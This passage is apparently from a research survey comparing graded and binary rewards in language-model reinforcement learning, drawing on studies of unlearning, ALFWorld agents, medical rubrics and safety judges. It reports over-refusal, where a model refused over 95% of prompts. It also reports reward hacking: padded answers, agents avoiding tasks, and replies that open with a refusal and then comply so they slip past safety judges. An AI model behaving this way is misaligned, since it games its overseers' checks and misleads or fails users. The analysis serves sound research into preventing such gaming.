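Correct answers and abstentions both have r = 1, so training multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. If training removes the wrong answers, abstention therefore grows most on the questions the model most often got wrong. Suppose that on an easy question the model was right 60% of the time, was wrong 35% and abstained 5%. Without the wrong answers, it will be right 92% of the time and abstain 8%. On a hard question where it was right 5% of the time, was wrong 90% and abstained 5%, it will abstain half the time.

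This works only if the penalty is strong enough. In one test with β at 0.001, the model gamed the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table used 0.001 without that problem, so the test was presumably on the smaller model. The researchers also stopped training if a model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

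The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a model can learn to abstain in general. The guard-only reward in the Qwen3Guard experiment likewise gave refusals the full reward, and the model trained on it refused over 95% of the test prompts. A three-label reward that ranks "I don't know" below a correct answer depends less on the penalty, because it gives the model a direct reason to answer.

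### When finer penalties teach faster

A graded reward can be worth the risk if it helps the model learn. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this on unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing what it knows about a particular target, such as the writer Stephen King. The paper compares three rewards based on a list of forbidden terms:

- The binary reward is 1 if the answer contains no forbidden term and 0 otherwise.
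- The count reward is e^(−n/τ), where n is the number of forbidden terms in the answer and τ sets how quickly the reward falls.
- The weighted reward subtracts a penalty for each forbidden term present, with larger penalties for terms more closely tied to the target.

The researchers trained Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on 20 targets for 1,500 steps each. The weighted reward lowered the model's scores on questions about the targets by 40% on average, compared with 37% for the binary reward and 35% for the count reward. Its main advantage was speed, since it took 500 steps to reach the level that the binary reward reached only at the end. None of the three rewards changed the model's general ability much.

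According to the abstract, both graded rewards consistently beat the binary one, but in the final results the count reward did slightly worse than the binary reward on all three measures of forgetting. One reason may be that the count reward was nearly binary itself. With the best value of τ, 0.5, one forbidden term lowers the reward from 1 to 0.14, and a second lowers it to 0.02.

Only the weighted reward reflects which mistakes matter most. In the paper's example, two peripheral terms with weights of 0.1 each reduce the reward to 0.8, while two central terms with weights of 0.9 each reduce it to zero. The gain therefore seems to come more from what the extra levels mean than from how many there are. All three rewards check only for particular words, so a model could earn full marks by describing the target without naming it. The experiment didn't compare how often this happened under each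 reward.

### A small reward that took over

Finer feedback can also displace the goal it was meant to support. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. Because successes were rare early on, the agents also earned a little at each step for predicting their next observation:

extra reward = 0.1 × (accuracy of this prediction − accuracy of the previous one)

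These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, which is small compared with 10. But when all four attempts in a group fail, almost nothing else varies, so dividing by the standard deviation turns differences of about 0.1 into advantages of 5 to 9. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, which made their predictions perfect, and they stopped completing tasks.

The study also used the same predictions without a reward, training the model to imitate the correct ones in a separate step. Control runs replaced the correct predictions with shuffled ones or with random words. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with one run per row.

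| Use of the predictions | Dividing by the SD | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 42.9 |
| Extra reward | Yes | 0.7 |
| None | No | 57.9 |
| Extra reward | No | 52.9 |
| Separate training, correct predictions | Yes | 68.6 |
| Separate training, shuffled predictions | Yes | 81.4 |
| Separate training, random words | Yes | 87.1 |

The paper concludes that how a signal enters training matters more than what it contains. The same predictions were disastrous when used as a reward but harmless when used in separate training, where even random words helped. The gain therefore seems to come from the extra training step itself, not from anything the model learned about its surroundings.

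Other results in the study show that this conclusion is too broad. Content did matter within the reward route. Agents that earned extra reward for answering questions about what they had seen earlier completed 44.3% of tasks, about the same as with no extra reward. A reward of pure noise with the same variance as the prediction reward cut completions to about 23% rather than zero, presumably because the agents couldn't learn to control the noise. The separate route wasn't always safe either. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on correct predictions reduced success to zero in two of three runs, while the one run with shuffled predictions reached 79.3%.

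The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a small graded reward becomes dangerous when the main reward is the same for every answer, the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the model can raise the small reward without doing the task. Here, every answer failed on the main reward, but a safety label that every answer passes would create the same risk with any remaining score.

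### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A rubric's total is a graded reward even when each criterion is pass or fail, and a model can exploit that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a reward that added up the criteria each answer met. It then scored the model on detailed rubrics like those used in training and, separately, on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers in both evaluations.

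The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One of them was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

The incentive to game the reward was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to name a relevant item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

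They then changed how the reward combined the criteria. Each row after the first averages three runs.

| Reward | Rubric score | Doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up one by one | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, all or nothing | 35.0 | 36.8 |
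| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

The last two rows compare binary and graded labels most directly, and their results are almost identical. Partial credit for a group of criteria did no harm. Rewarding each small criterion separately did the damage, because it let the model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Shorter answers didn't fix this. Grouping solved only part of the problem, since even the best reward left the model far below its starting point on the doctors' criteria.

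In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors in the yes-or-no verdicts themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and counted how many all three rejected.

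With the weak grader on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common grading error was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. So a binary verdict doesn't protect against gaming if the grader passes answers it should fail.

Training with the strong grader didn't solve the problem either. Judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to whether its claims were true or it left out things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but Xia, Xu and Shi (2026)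 also found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores on some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose.

The two explanations are compatible. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics leave out, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points to how the criteria are added together. Keeping the criteria word for word and changing only how they were combined recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so missing criteria could account for much of the rest.

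### Do models stop just inside the line?

The clearest evidence that models do only as much as a pass mark requires comes from an image task. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw a box around an object and scored each box by its overlap with the correct one. The table shows the share of boxes that reached each level of overlap.

| Training reward | Overlap of 0.5 | Overlap of 0.75 | Overlap of 0.9 |
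|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous overlap | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All values are approximate. The two pass-or-fail rows used the same training algorithm, but the continuous reward used a different one. Between the pass-or-fail rows, raising the pass threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 more than doubled the share of boxes that reached 0.75.

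For safety, no one seems to have directly measured whether training makes answers cluster just inside a guard model's threshold. *Don't Walk the Line* argues that a model trained to avoid a filter would learn to write answers that barely pass, where the filter makes the most mistakes. But it measured models only before and after its own remedy, which rewards distance from the threshold, and did not measure a model trained simply to pass the filter. Before the remedy, between 7% and 20% of answers to attempted jailbreaks, depending on the model, scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Afterwards, at most 3% did.

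*Jev-as-a-Reward* compared a safety judge's probability with a pass-or-fail version of it and found a different kind of gaming. The researchers tracked answers that a separate guard model flagged as harmful but the judge rated at least 93% likely to be safe. As a share of all answers to harmful prompts, these rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two pass-or-fail runs and fell in all 11 runs that used the probability, in one case from 1.48% to 0.54%.

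The pass-or-fail line was at a 50% probability of harm, and the extra harmful answers scored well below it. The measure doesn't count answers nearer the line, so there could have been clustering there too. The increase was statistically significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and its true size is uncertain. When people checked similar answers from two of the probability runs, they judged only about 13% of those flagged by the guard model to be harmful.

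The graded reward did not prevent gaming with every judge. When the probability came from WildGuard instead, the rate of harmful answers confidently passed as safe, measured with a second reference model, rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Most of the answers behind that rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for.
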